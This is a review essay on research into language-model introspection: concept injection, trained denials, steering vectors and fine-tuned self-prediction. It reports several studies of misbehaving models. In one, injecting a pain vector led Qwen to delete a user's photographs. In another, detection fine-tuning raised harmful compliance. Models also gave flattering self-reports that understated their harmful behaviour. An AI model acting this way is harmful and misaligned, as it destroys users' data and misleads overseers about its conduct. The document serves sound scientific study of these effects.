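If a denial hides a detection, the network might contain some sign of the detection while the model says no. *Latent Introspection* looks for one in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a post-trained model with 64 layers. Vogel and colleagues end the injection before they ask about it, as Vogel did in the earlier experiments, so the model can rely only on what it has stored. They start its reply with "The answer is" and measure the probability that the next word is "yes", which reveals changes too small to show up in a few hundred sampled answers.

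When the model had only an accurate description of the experiment to help it, an injection raised the probability that it answered yes from 0.2% to 0.3%, so someone who read only the answers would see it almost always say no.

The researchers then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations at an earlier layer. They had injected the concepts in layers 21 to 42. On injection trials, a preference for yes appeared around layer 48 and peaked near layer 60, where it approached 100% under the best prompts. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

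Vogel and colleagues consider it possible that post-training put a denial into those last layers. They also suggest that the model may have learned from pretraining text that AIs cannot introspect, or that it may default to "no" when a question is unfamiliar. They tested none of these explanations. The most direct test of the first would be to run the same experiment on the base model.

vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, in a LessWrong post about an earlier version of the work (vgel is Vogel's username), compare the model to an ecosystem of circuits. Some push down claims of introspection whatever happens, while others push towards yes only when there has been an injection. This would explain both the small shift in the output and the larger signal before it. However, Lederman and Mahowald, who found a similar late drop in two larger models, object that a readable trace of an injected concept shows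 only that its effects persist. It does not show that the model has recognised it, and Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

### Accurate, false and poetic prompts

Changing the prompt can bring the signal out. Qwen's detection rate rose to 39.9%, with hardly any false positives, when the prompt included a document that explains how a model can use its earlier internal states, states that claims to the contrary are wrong, and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. In the November 2026 revision of *Latent Introspection*, Vogel and colleagues also tried a cheerful text about gardening and one about the history of human introspection. Neither helped nearly as much, so a positive tone or the topic of introspection cannot explain the effect.

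In one version of the prompt, the researchers falsely told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights towards a concept. With the same document, accuracy (the average of the rates of correct yes and correct no answers) was 84% with this false description and 70% with the true one.

A vague prompt, which asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, reached 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text. Poetic language about echoes and lingering thoughts gave the best results when the model picked the injected concept from a list, at least in the late layers where the researchers read its choice. But when they combined the accurate description with a poetic document about attention, the model said yes 47% of the time without an injection and less often with one.

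Vogel and colleagues suggest that talk of manipulating a model's internals triggers a trained denial, and that vague or poetic wording avoids it. That would fit Macar and colleagues' results, but there is a simpler explanation for some of the success of vague wording. An injected concept may well be salient in the sense that it influences what the model is about to write, so a model could answer the vague question correctly without registering the interference. Neither explanation accounts for the benefit of filler text.

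The document's effect also varies between post-trained models. It raised accuracy from 55% to 88.6% in Qwen2.5 72B but lowered it from 75.2% to 37.9% in Llama 3.3 70B, mainly because Llama began to say yes to almost everything, which raised its false positive rate to 97%. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the Qwen models must already have had whatever they used to answer.

### Adding one vector to every trial

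Researchers can also push a model towards reporting by adding a vector to its activations on every trial. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) shows how much the result can depend on the question. In the study, a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, has to distinguish injected concepts from things shown in images.

Whether the push revealed information or created false claims depended on the prompt. Under a prompt that put injections first, the model reported no injections without the push. With it, the model reported injections on 80% of trials and gave a clean report of the right concept on 38.7%, with one false report across 12 neutral images. Under the study's standard prompt, the push mainly produced false reports, on 83% of neutral images, of thoughts such as "apple" and "happiness". Under a prompt adapted from Lindsey's, it raised yes answers to 39% but clean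 reports to only 2.7%. The model often listed the injected concept among the things it saw, so the push did not correct its mistake about where the concept came from.

Macar and colleagues trained a vector of this kind for Gemma. They used 400 concepts, with equal numbers of injection and control trials, and adjusted only the vector until Gemma answered both kinds of trial correctly. They then tested it on 100 concepts not used in training. The best version, at layer 29, raised the detection rate by 74.7 points and the introspection rate by 54.7 points, with no false positives.

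There is a good argument that the trained vector reveals an ability the model already had. The vector is the same on every trial, so it carries no information about whether there has been an injection. The model must therefore distinguish the two kinds of trial using the rest of the network, which training the vector did not change. The vector also helps when the injection comes in a later layer than the vector, and the layers that matter for detection stay much the same.

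But this does not show that Gemma became more sensitive. The vector contains a general push towards "YES" and suppresses the most important gate, which looks a lot like lowering the threshold for reporting an injection. A gain of 74.7 points means that Gemma detected at most 25.3% of injections before and at least 74.7% after. If the true false positive rate was 1% afterwards, a change of threshold alone would require a rate of about 0.01% or less before. That is low, but an observed rate of zero doesn't rule it out.

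The improvement did not extend to other kinds of self-knowledge. Macar and colleagues tested whether Gemma could recognise answers that someone else had written for it. With the vector, it recognised 16.1% of them, down from 36.3%, and wrongly disowned 3.1% of its own answers, down from 5.6%. Its sensitivity (d′) therefore fell from 1.2 to 0.9, and it became more willing to claim answers as its own. It also became less likely to mention hints that had changed its answers to exam questions. Macar and colleagues suspect that training on short, confident answers caused much of this.

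### Training models to detect injections

Fine-tuning the weights on injections produces the highest scores, but it is also the most likely to install a new ability. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven post-trained models on 500 concepts, along with random vectors for which the correct answer was "no injection". On 121 new concepts, the detection rate of the best model, Qwen2.5 32B, rose from 7.9% to 95.5%, and it named 71.2% of the concepts. Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%. None of the models made a false report in 125 control trials, which rules out false-report rates above about 2.4%.

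The training seems to have taught the models to detect a particular family of vectors rather than disturbances in general. Rivera and Africa computed concept vectors in ten other ways and gave them all the same length. Gemma 2 9B detected between 64% and 96% of those that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors (a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more), but at most 9% of those with a similarity below 0.3. Some of the vectors it missed came from standard ways of finding concepts.

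Even this detector relies partly on processing that existed before fine-tuning. In the trained Gemma, different injected vectors gradually turn towards one shared direction as they pass through the layers, and the model outputs "yes" when the result points in that direction. Before fine-tuning, the network already transformed injected vectors in a similarly regular way, but the result did not point in a direction that triggers a report. Rivera and Africa conclude that training redirected an existing process.

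The training also had harmful side effects. Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, although slightly weakening the fine-tuning recovered some of this loss without reducing detection. Qwen2.5 32B's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23%. This looks like the reverse of Macar and colleagues' experiment, where weaker refusals led to more detection. But there may be no special link between refusal and detection, because even light fine-tuning for other purposes can weaken refusals.

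Hahami and colleagues used introspection fine-tuning to teach small Llama models to say which of ten sentences had received an injection. Averaged over layers and strengths, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. At its best setting, it rose from 15.4% to 100%. The 3- and 8-billion-parameter models could already reach 100% at their best settings, and training mainly helped them at other settings. There is therefore little reason to think the smallest model had the ability before training, whereas training seems to have extended an ability the larger models already had.

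The researchers say that the smallest model's new skill carried over to a task it had not been trained on, choosing which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. Its average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but chance is 50%, so after training it did about as well on average as guessing. It reached 100% at its best setting, which suggests that the skill transfers under some conditions.

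### Little transfer to related abilities

If training had revealed a general ability to monitor internal states, we would expect related skills to improve too. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman tested this on the post-trained Gemma 3 27B in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*. They trained one variant only to detect injections and another to also name the injected concept. Some of their prompts asked for code words, such as "east" for an injection and "west" for none, so a general tendency to answer yes would not be enough to succeed.

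Both variants classified every injection and control trial correctly when tested on concepts absent from training. Without this training, Gemma reported injections on 37.2% of injection trials and 75.4% of control trials, even when instructed to answer briefly. The same production model made no false reports in Macar and colleagues' standard test, so that result is partly due to how they asked.

Before training, the model named 0% of the injected concepts. The variant trained only to detect injections named 2.6%, and the variant trained to name the concepts got 84.6% right. Thompson and colleagues also repeated Lindsey's test of thinking about a word on request, and neither variant improved significantly.

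Finally, they asked the models whether an injected concept was living or nonliving, where one might find it, and what its opposite was, and told them not to name it. The detection variant answered "living" for all six concepts in the first test, including concrete and spears. The naming variant sometimes gave the concept away, as with "Popes". The trained variants showed no clear advantage in these tests, though the tests were very small.

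Thompson and colleagues conclude that detecting injections may have little to do with having a model of one's own mind, but they still think that Gemma had a latent ability for the task, because it learned so quickly. Fast learning is weak evidence of a latent ability, because a model could quickly learn to report the trace a disturbance leaves without any prior ability to do so. Rubin and colleagues found such a trace in networks with random weights. A probe reading it 256 tokens later identified the disturbed sentence 21.5% of the time, compared with 10.9% without a disturbance.

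### When removing the denial is not enough

One experiment clearly failed to support the denial hypothesis. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected a direction for pain that other researchers had found in open models. Those researchers had also released fine-tuned additions that remove the models' trained claim that an AI has no feelings. If that claim were the main obstacle to reporting the pain, models with the addition should report it more often.

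Ferrara added a pain vector while a model worked on a neutral task, then asked whether anything had changed, offering pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing as answers. Without its trained denial, Qwen2.5 7B chose the non-emotional push more often, but it also did so on control trials. Qwen2.5 32B named the injected pain on none of 2,880 trials, counting runs with and without the addition. Keeping the vector active during the question and the answer hardly helped. At about the strength the original researchers used, no model named pain on more than 1.9% of trials.

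The injection was strong. A probe could distinguish pain from sadness in the activations with at least 98% accuracy, and the injection also changed behaviour. When Qwen2.5 32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs on 80% to 83% of trials with the pain vector and on 16% to 29% with the sadness vector.

These results are compatible with those from Gemma, because the models, vectors and questions all differed. Removing a claim about feelings may also leave a more general default "no" in place. But the results do show that a model can fail to report a strong internal state even when it has no trained denial to hide it. Such a model needs something to connect the state to its answer, and Ferrara supplied that connection by training. After training on 80 tasks, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models reported the injected state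 correctly on all 40 new ones. However, they reported many of the states left out of training as nothing, and gave most of the others the name of a similar state they had learned.

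## What fine-tuned self-prediction studies measure, and how they compare

Ferrara had to train models before they could report an injected state. Another line of research, which began before concept injection, also trains models as part of the test but does not manipulate their activations. Researchers fine-tune a model, ask it how it would respond to a prompt or what tendencies it has, and compare its answer with its behavior.

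These studies must also account for differences between model variants, because researchers fine-tune a model and then test the resulting variant. A good result may reflect information the original model already had about itself, or only answers the new variant learned to give during fine-tuning.

### Two models predict one

Binder and colleagues carried out the best-known study of this kind in 2024. They asked a model hypothetical questions about one property of the answer it would give to a prompt. For example, if the model would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the correct answer to a question about the second character of its response would be "u". They also asked whether its next number would be even, or whether it would choose the option that brings in more money. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave it the prompt on its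 own, in a separate conversation, to see how it actually responded.

They asked for a property because a model could produce the full response by ignoring the hypothetical question and simply continuing the prompt.

The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Before fine-tuning, they were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour from six datasets and tested them on six others, asking about the same properties in both. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

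The researchers trained a second model, B, on the same number and mix of such examples to control for what any outsider could learn from them. If the first model, A, still predicted its own behavior better than B did, A presumably had privileged access to information that was not in the examples.

| | Accuracy in predicting Llama 70B | Accuracy in predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
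| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behavior more accurately than another model did. General ability cannot explain this, since GPT-4o was the stronger model but predicted Llama less accurately than Llama predicted itself. Too little training data is also unlikely to explain it, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. For GPT-3.5, the advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

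The training examples gave only the most likely answer to each prompt, but self-trained Llama also learned to predict how often it would give less likely answers, which Binder and colleagues measured by sampling its answers repeatedly. On a task about the second letter of an animal's name, its average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7, whereas GPT-4o trained on Llama's answers had an error of 21.3.

### What happens when the behaviour changes

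Binder and colleagues next fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions in the new data. This changed the model's behaviour, including on prompts outside that data. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The model was therefore not just repeating what it had learned about its old behaviour. GPT-4 gave similar results, but the effect was weaker in GPT-3.5.

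*Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes something similar in Qwen3-8B, which was trained to explain how hints affected its answers to exam questions. The experiment varied the share of training labels that agreed with the model's current behaviour. When at least 70% agreed, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. When 60% or less agreed, the explanations matched neither well. Training labels can evidently be somewhat wrong or out of date and still teach a model to describe what it does now.

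Binder and colleagues' models failed to predict properties of their longer responses. When asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. This may be because the models predict themselves by self-simulation, which means they compute the response internally and then work out the property they were asked about. This is feasible for one word, but a model can hardly compute a whole film review before it writes the first word of its answer.

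Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would give in to a user who asked "Are you sure?" It predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. The training did not make models consistently better at other tests of self-knowledge or at coordinating with copies of themselves.

### Is the advantage just similarity?

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) offers a different explanation for A's advantage. GPT-4o and Llama differ in their training data and much else. If models are better at predicting models that resemble them, A will predict itself best, since no model resembles A more than A itself. To be evidence of privileged access, A's advantage would have to be larger than this similarity explains.

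They looked for such an advantage in 21 open models, without any fine-tuning. One of their tests used pairs of sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is". They measured which sentence the model found more probable:

Δ_direct = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

Then they asked the model which sentence was better English, 1 or 2, and measured its preference between the two answers, averaged over both orders of presentation:

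Δ_asked = log P("1") − log P("2")

If a model can consult its own probabilities, Δ_asked for model A should correlate more strongly with Δ_direct for A than with Δ_direct for an equally suitable model B. The researchers calculated this correlation for every pair of models and used a regression to control for how similar the two models' probabilities were. They did the same for the choice between two possible next words, in texts ranging from Wikipedia to random strings of words. They found no additional correlation within the same model in either test, including among models with at least 70 billion parameters.

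The regression has a weakness, though. Suppose A's answers depend on A's own probabilities and otherwise only on noise. Then

r(A's answers, B's probabilities) = r(A's answers, A's probabilities) × r(A's probabilities, B's probabilities)

This falls steadily as B becomes less similar to A, with no jump when A and B are the same model. A model could therefore be reading its own probabilities and still show no extra advantage once the regression controls for similarity.

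The size of the correlations supports Song and colleagues' conclusion better than the missing advantage does. On the 294 sentence pairs that divided the models, the published coefficients imply that a model's answers had an average correlation of about 0.135 with its own probabilities and about 0.105 with those of models from other families. They also imply that the probabilities of models from different families correlated at only about 0.2. Given that, the formula above predicts roughly 0.03 instead of 0.105. So the answers seem to come mostly from knowledge that all the models share, such as what counts as good English.

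### What the base and instruct pairs show

Song and colleagues included base and post-trained (instruct) versions of Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1, with 8 to 405 billion. If a model's answers fitted its own probabilities better than those of its base or instruct counterpart, the coefficient for these pairs would have been negative. The coefficients were between +0.002 and +0.026 in the six analyses, and none differed significantly from zero. Allowing for similarity, a model's answers about English therefore fitted its counterpart's probabilities about as well as its own.

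This does not show whether post-training improves or weakens introspection. The analysis combines instruct models' answers about base models' probabilities with base models' answers about instruct models' probabilities, and it includes no separate results for how well each kind of model's answers match its own probabilities. There were also few pairs of base and instruct models, so the regression could easily have failed to detect a small advantage.

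The study included several OLMo 2 base models that differed only in the random order of their training data. A model's answers to the grammar questions correlated at 0.134 with its own probabilities and at 0.145 with those of the other OLMo models. The difference is not significant, but its direction is the opposite of what privileged access would produce.

None of this refutes Binder and colleagues, whose models also showed little self-knowledge before fine-tuning. But they did not test the similarity explanation directly, which would have required training a close relative of A to predict A. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) provides some evidence for both self-knowledge and similarity. Fine-tuned models explained their own internal features, and the effects of changing their activations or inputs, better than other models did, including more capable ones.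 But the other models also explained the target model's features better the more they resembled it.

### Describing a tendency learned from examples

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, then asked them to describe themselves. In one experiment, as Lindsey recounts it, a model that had learned to make risky choices was asked about its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries and answered "Risk-seeking". A model trained on insecure code could also state that it wrote insecure code. The training data showed the behaviour without describing it, and the question gave no examples.

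The model has learned more than its training examples state, but not necessarily through introspection. Song and colleagues suggest that pretraining text may already associate insecure code with admissions of having written it. Training a model to take risks might also make it call itself risk-seeking as a side effect.

In a later experiment, summarised in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Wang and others taught a model the behaviour by training only a vector that is added to its activations. The model could sometimes still describe its tendency. Lindsey takes this as a sign that these self-descriptions partly rely on a mechanism similar to the one behind injection reports. But the result could also occur without the model monitoring anything, because a vector that stands for something like "risk" could influence both the model's choices and the words it uses about itself.

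Such self-descriptions can change when a variant gets further training. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to cause emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, training on something narrow, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, makes a model harmful more generally. They then reversed the effect with more training. The misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful than the original and the realigned models did.

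The ratings were right, but a model that gives disturbing answers to all kinds of questions may well give one about itself too. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes this kind of self-awareness, which models show without being trained to describe themselves, as unreliable.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

It would be harder for a model to describe a random set of numbers by luck or association. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a flat and Thor for a refrigerator. The two options in each choice differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute and chose the option with the higher value of

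w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where *w* is a weight and *x* is the option's score on that attribute. If Macbeth's weight for ceiling height is +80 and his weight for floor area is −40, he likes high ceilings and small flats. The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights.

The researchers then had the models make new choices and estimated the models' weights from those choices. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the training had largely worked. In separate conversations, where the models could not look back at their choices, the researchers asked how heavily they would weigh each attribute. The weights the models reported correlated with the ones they used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the same production models without this fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common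 sense about flats and refrigerators cannot explain the result.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report weights, using correct answers for half of the characters, and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For comparison, the highest correlation the researchers know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

The training also helped the models report preferences that nobody had deliberately given them. Plunkett and colleagues introduced 100 new characters and let the models decide what each would prefer, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would choose. For these choices, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini.

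This shows that the benefit extends beyond the preferences the researchers trained in, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the first experiment. The new preferences came from the model's general idea of what such a character would like, and another model might well have a similar idea. Practice at reporting may have taught the models to turn such ideas into numbers more accurately. Training a second model on the same reports, as in Binder and colleagues' experiment, would help check this. It is also unclear whether the benefit extends beyond choices between options with several attributes.

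Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. They acknowledge that learning the weights may also have taught the models to report them correctly. *Can LLMs Introspect?* similarly argues that the reports may reflect stored knowledge instead of monitoring of a decision as it happens.

### Replications and replies in 2026

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) repeated Binder and colleagues' self-prediction training on four newer models and tested them on categories of behaviour the training had not covered.

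| Model | Before training | After training | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% | 73.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% | 70.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% | 64.7% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% | 71.4% | 38.4% |

These figures confirm that training greatly improves self-prediction. But they cannot show privileged access, because they include no comparison with a second model trained on the same answers.

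The same training did little to improve self-reports of general tendencies, such as how often a model gives up a correct answer in each exam subject when a user disagrees. Across several such evaluations, the correlation between self-reports and behavior went from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama, from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen, and from 0.03 to −0.03 for Gemma.

Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis to explain this. A model's response to one prompt forms inside the network as it processes that prompt, so training only has to connect the report to something already there. But no single run of the network contains the rate at which the model does something across hundreds of prompts, so training can only teach that rate as a fact. The hypothesis would also explain why Binder and colleagues' models failed on long responses, which don't form in a single run either.

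Blandfort and Pawar also trained models directly on their own rates of behaviour. This improved some self-descriptions but also changed the behaviour. Llama's score on a measure of how readily it agrees shifted by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.05 for Gemma. A model can therefore learn to describe its earlier behaviour accurately, but that description may no longer quite fit after the training.

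Training can also make a model easier for everyone to predict. On a test of demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's self-report and its behaviour rose by 0.41 after training on rates. But the correlation between Gemma's behaviour and the average behaviour of other models also rose, by 0.12, because the training had made Gemma more typical. When Llama received Binder-style training, this effect accounted for essentially all of its gain on the same test. Binder and colleagues checked for a similar problem in their own experiment by comparing prompts on which the models' behaviour was about equally varied before and after training, and their results held.

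Without special training, models seem to have learned more about AI assistants than about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar gave models the exact questions from nine evaluations and asked them to predict their own rates of behaviour. These predictions correlated at 0.24 with the actual rates. The correlation was 0.28 when the question was about capable AI agents in general, and 0.35 for the average of other models' predictions about themselves.

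Asking in the second person mainly made the answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models given only a description of the situation gave rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a test of dangerous behaviour under pressure, they denied any such behaviour when the question named a particular model, but still gave useful answers about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar attribute this to safety training. The denial looks much like the trained denials in the injection test, though removing it here reveals knowledge about assistants in general.

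In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison between self-trained and cross-trained models with a more practical question, asking whether a certain change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. In one example, Gemma described the output of a short program wrongly in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in one of 30.

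They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer such questions, with one version of each model trained on data about itself and another on data about the other model. The cross-trained version did as well as the self-trained one in both cases, so there was no sign of privileged access. This agrees with the earlier result on "Are you sure?" questions. Predicting the effect of a change may be too hard for a model to do by simulating itself, since it would have to work out its behaviour both with and without the change.

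*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) supports the opposite view. A model's explanations of its own answers helped other models predict its behaviour more than explanations written by different models did, even when those models were stronger. Seeing their own written reasoning might have helped some models, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not produce such reasoning, also had an advantage. But the explanations used for comparison came only from other model families, so similarity could also explain this result.

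*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, cites a finding by Song and others that models predicted their own sampling temperature (how randomly they pick tokens) no better than that of other models. The evidence for privileged access is therefore strongest for properties of a single short answer, but even for these, nobody has ruled out similarity as the explanation by training a closely related model for comparison.

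### Facts about behaviour and current states

The main experiments differ from concept injection in what the model reports and in what the fine-tuning contributes.

| Study | What the model reports | How the truth is known | Variants tested | What fine-tuning changed | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | A current state: an injected concept | The researcher injected it | Production, helpful-only and base Claude models | Nothing; no fine-tuning for the test | Claiming injections as often on control trials, or naming the wrong concept |
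| Binder and colleagues | A fact about behaviour: a property of one answer | Run the prompt | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, mainly after fine-tuning | Taught self-prediction and slightly shifted behaviour | A second model predicts just as well |
| Song and colleagues | A judgement about sentences or words | Read the model's probabilities | 21 open models, including base and instruct pairs | Nothing; no fine-tuning | Answers fit a similar model's probabilities just as well |
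| Betley and colleagues | A fact about behaviour: a learned tendency | The researchers trained it in | Models fine-tuned to have the tendency | Taught the tendency without describing it | The description does not match the tendency |
| Plunkett and colleagues | The weights behind its choices | Estimate them from the choices | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, before and after fine-tuning | Taught the weights, then how to report them | Reports are no better than those of the original model |

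Some researchers have also fine-tuned models to detect injections, so the two kinds of study differ in what the model reports, not in whether it was fine-tuned.

Lindsey reserves "introspection" for a model's access to its own internal states. When a model reports how it would respond in some situation, he prefers "self-modeling", "self-knowledge" or "self-simulation", so he would not call most of the self-prediction results introspection. For example, a person may know that they would panic in a cave without feeling any panic now. *Introspection Adapters* makes much the same distinction but calls both kinds introspection, using "trait introspection" for learned behaviour and "state introspection" for current states.

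Lindsey accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, and thinks this is because a model has privileged access to the abstractions it has learned. But he sees no evidence in these studies that the models are explicitly aware of their own processing.

The distinction is less clear if self-simulation is the right explanation. When a model works out "Fuji" internally and reports "u", its report may depend on a current state of its network, even though the question was about a hypothetical answer. We can't tell from self-prediction scores whether the model also represents that state as its own.

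Binder and colleagues say that a model learns a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. By this definition, knowing that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6 is not introspection, because other models can work it out. Neither is GPT-4o's knowledge of its own name, which it probably got from its training data. But if a model correctly says that it is bad at three-digit multiplication, this could be introspection, provided that fact could not be inferred from its training data.

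Lindsey considers this definition too weak because it does not exclude a model that learns about itself by reading what it has just written. The objection is fair, but it does not affect the main experiment, in which the model has to answer before it has written anything.

Outsiders can apply Binder and colleagues' definition to a company's production model without access to its activations, as long as the company lets them fine-tune it. The definition also covers facts about future behaviour, which are often what users and developers want to know. However, the verdict depends on which model B is used to predict model A. A better B might predict A as well as A predicts itself, which would show that what looked like introspection could be inferred from the evidence. Binder and colleagues also gave B examples of A's behaviour instead of A's full training data, so their experiment only approximated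 the definition.

The most useful experiment on the effects of post-training would combine the two approaches. Neither Binder and colleagues nor Plunkett and colleagues compared a base model with its own post-trained version. Researchers could take the Olmo checkpoints from before and after each stage of post-training and train each one to predict both its own answers and those of the other checkpoints. The other checkpoints would provide the close comparison that Song and colleagues found missing, and the results would show whether a model's advantage in predicting itself grows at the same stage as its ability to detect injections.

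## Whether detecting an injection amounts to introspection

Predicting one's own answers and detecting an injection may be quite different abilities, partly because it is unclear what a model responds to when it detects an injection. In the Olmo experiments, DPO widened the gap between how often the model said yes on injection trials and on control trials. This gap shows that the injection affects the answer. The model may have detected that its own activations are abnormal, which many people would call introspection in some sense. But the injection could also make the prompt look strange to the model, or incline it towards an answer that leads up to the injected concept.

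### Noticing that something happened

In *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that a model might notice that something has happened without knowing what. This is an earlier version of the paper in which they repeated Lindsey's experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They added 771 common nouns to Lindsey's 50 concepts and ran 61,575 injection trials on Qwen and 26,272 on Llama. Neither model reported a thought on a control trial. Qwen reported over half of the injections at its best layer but rarely named the right concept.

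Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Because the grader counted loosely related words as correct, the guesses it marked wrong would be expected to have little to do with the injection. But the grading doesn't explain why so many of them were the same word. Qwen seems to default to "apple", which it gives a probability of 97% when simply asked to name a word.

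Lederman and Mahowald also stopped the injection just before Qwen began its answer. Qwen reported about as many injections as before, but mentioned the right concept much less often, especially when the injection was in the middle or later layers. Much of its success at naming concepts therefore came from the vector making the right word more likely while it wrote. In separate repeated trials at early layers, Qwen named the right concept every time for only nine of 6,568 combinations of concept, layer and injection strength.

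This fits the finding that Gemma uses largely separate circuits for detection and identification. It also means that the introspection rate, which requires the model to name the injected concept correctly, is a poor measure of detection. A variant could score higher because the same vector has a stronger effect on its wording.

### Judging the strength of an injection

A model that cannot identify the injected concept might still detect other properties of the injection, such as its strength. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on several tasks with the same kind of injection. The table shows the model's success at the best combination of layer, strength and vector type, and its average success across all combinations.

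| Task | Chance | Best setting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey's question: report and name the thought | About 0% | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Say whether a given concept was injected | 50% | 60.0% | 19.6% |
| Pick the concept from two options | 50% | 55.6% | 24.2% |
| Pick the concept from ten options | 10% | 18.2% | 2.3% |
| Classify the strength as weak, moderate, strong or very strong | 25% | 70.0% | 18.3% |

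Hahami and colleagues point out that Lindsey reported the same 20% rate for Claude, and that the ability almost disappears when the question changes. They conclude that the model has partial introspection, with better access to the strength of an injection than to its content. When they injected two concepts at once, the model never named both.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Most of the averages are below chance, probably because incoherent answers count as failures. The researchers generated answers without randomness and tested only a few concepts, and the percentages appear to be counts out of about ten (18.2% is two in eleven, and 55.6% is five in nine). If so, the 20% rate that matches Claude's reflects success on only two concepts, at the best of many settings.

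The result for strength has a more serious problem. Each setting fixes the strength, so every trial at that setting has the same correct answer. The best setting used a strength of 9, which counts as moderate. A model that answered "moderate" 70% of the time, whatever happened inside it, would score 70% at that setting, so 25% is the wrong baseline. The group's later test, which asked the model to compare two injected sentences, avoids this problem because the correct answer varies. The model's success on that test is much better evidence that it has some access to strength.

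The later work also suggests how such access might arise. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of five sentences at layer 2 and looked at the attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between positions in the text. In layer 3, all 32 heads increased their attention most to the sentence with the injection. The answer formed more slowly, and predictions read from the activations identified the right sentence 28% of the time at layer 4 and 72% at layer 20. The network also gradually damped the disturbance, which may be why the model could not locate injections in late layers. The researchers think the model used the same mechanisms it uses for ordinary text, with no circuit specifically for introspection.

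### Inferring an injection from strange text

Lindsey's prompt could give a model a way to detect an injection without direct access to its activations. Adding the vector for bread makes the model assign a higher probability to text about bread and a lower probability to other text. The prompt and the prewritten "Ok." that serves as the model's own reply may then seem off topic to the model. If the model treats odd text as a sign that someone has injected a thought, it will often be right. Lederman and Mahowald call this probability matching and compare it to inferring that you are drunk because the world is spinning.

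One test of whether detecting an injection amounts to introspection used a transcript in which a researcher puts Lindsey's question to another AI, whose only reply is "Ok." Models read the transcript with a concept vector added to their own activations, then answered whether the other AI had received a thought. The other AI was fictional, so there was nothing to detect. The models always said no without an injection but often said yes with one. Qwen said yes most often when the injection was at about the layers where it was best at naming concepts. Some apparent self-knowledge therefore seems to come from judging the text.

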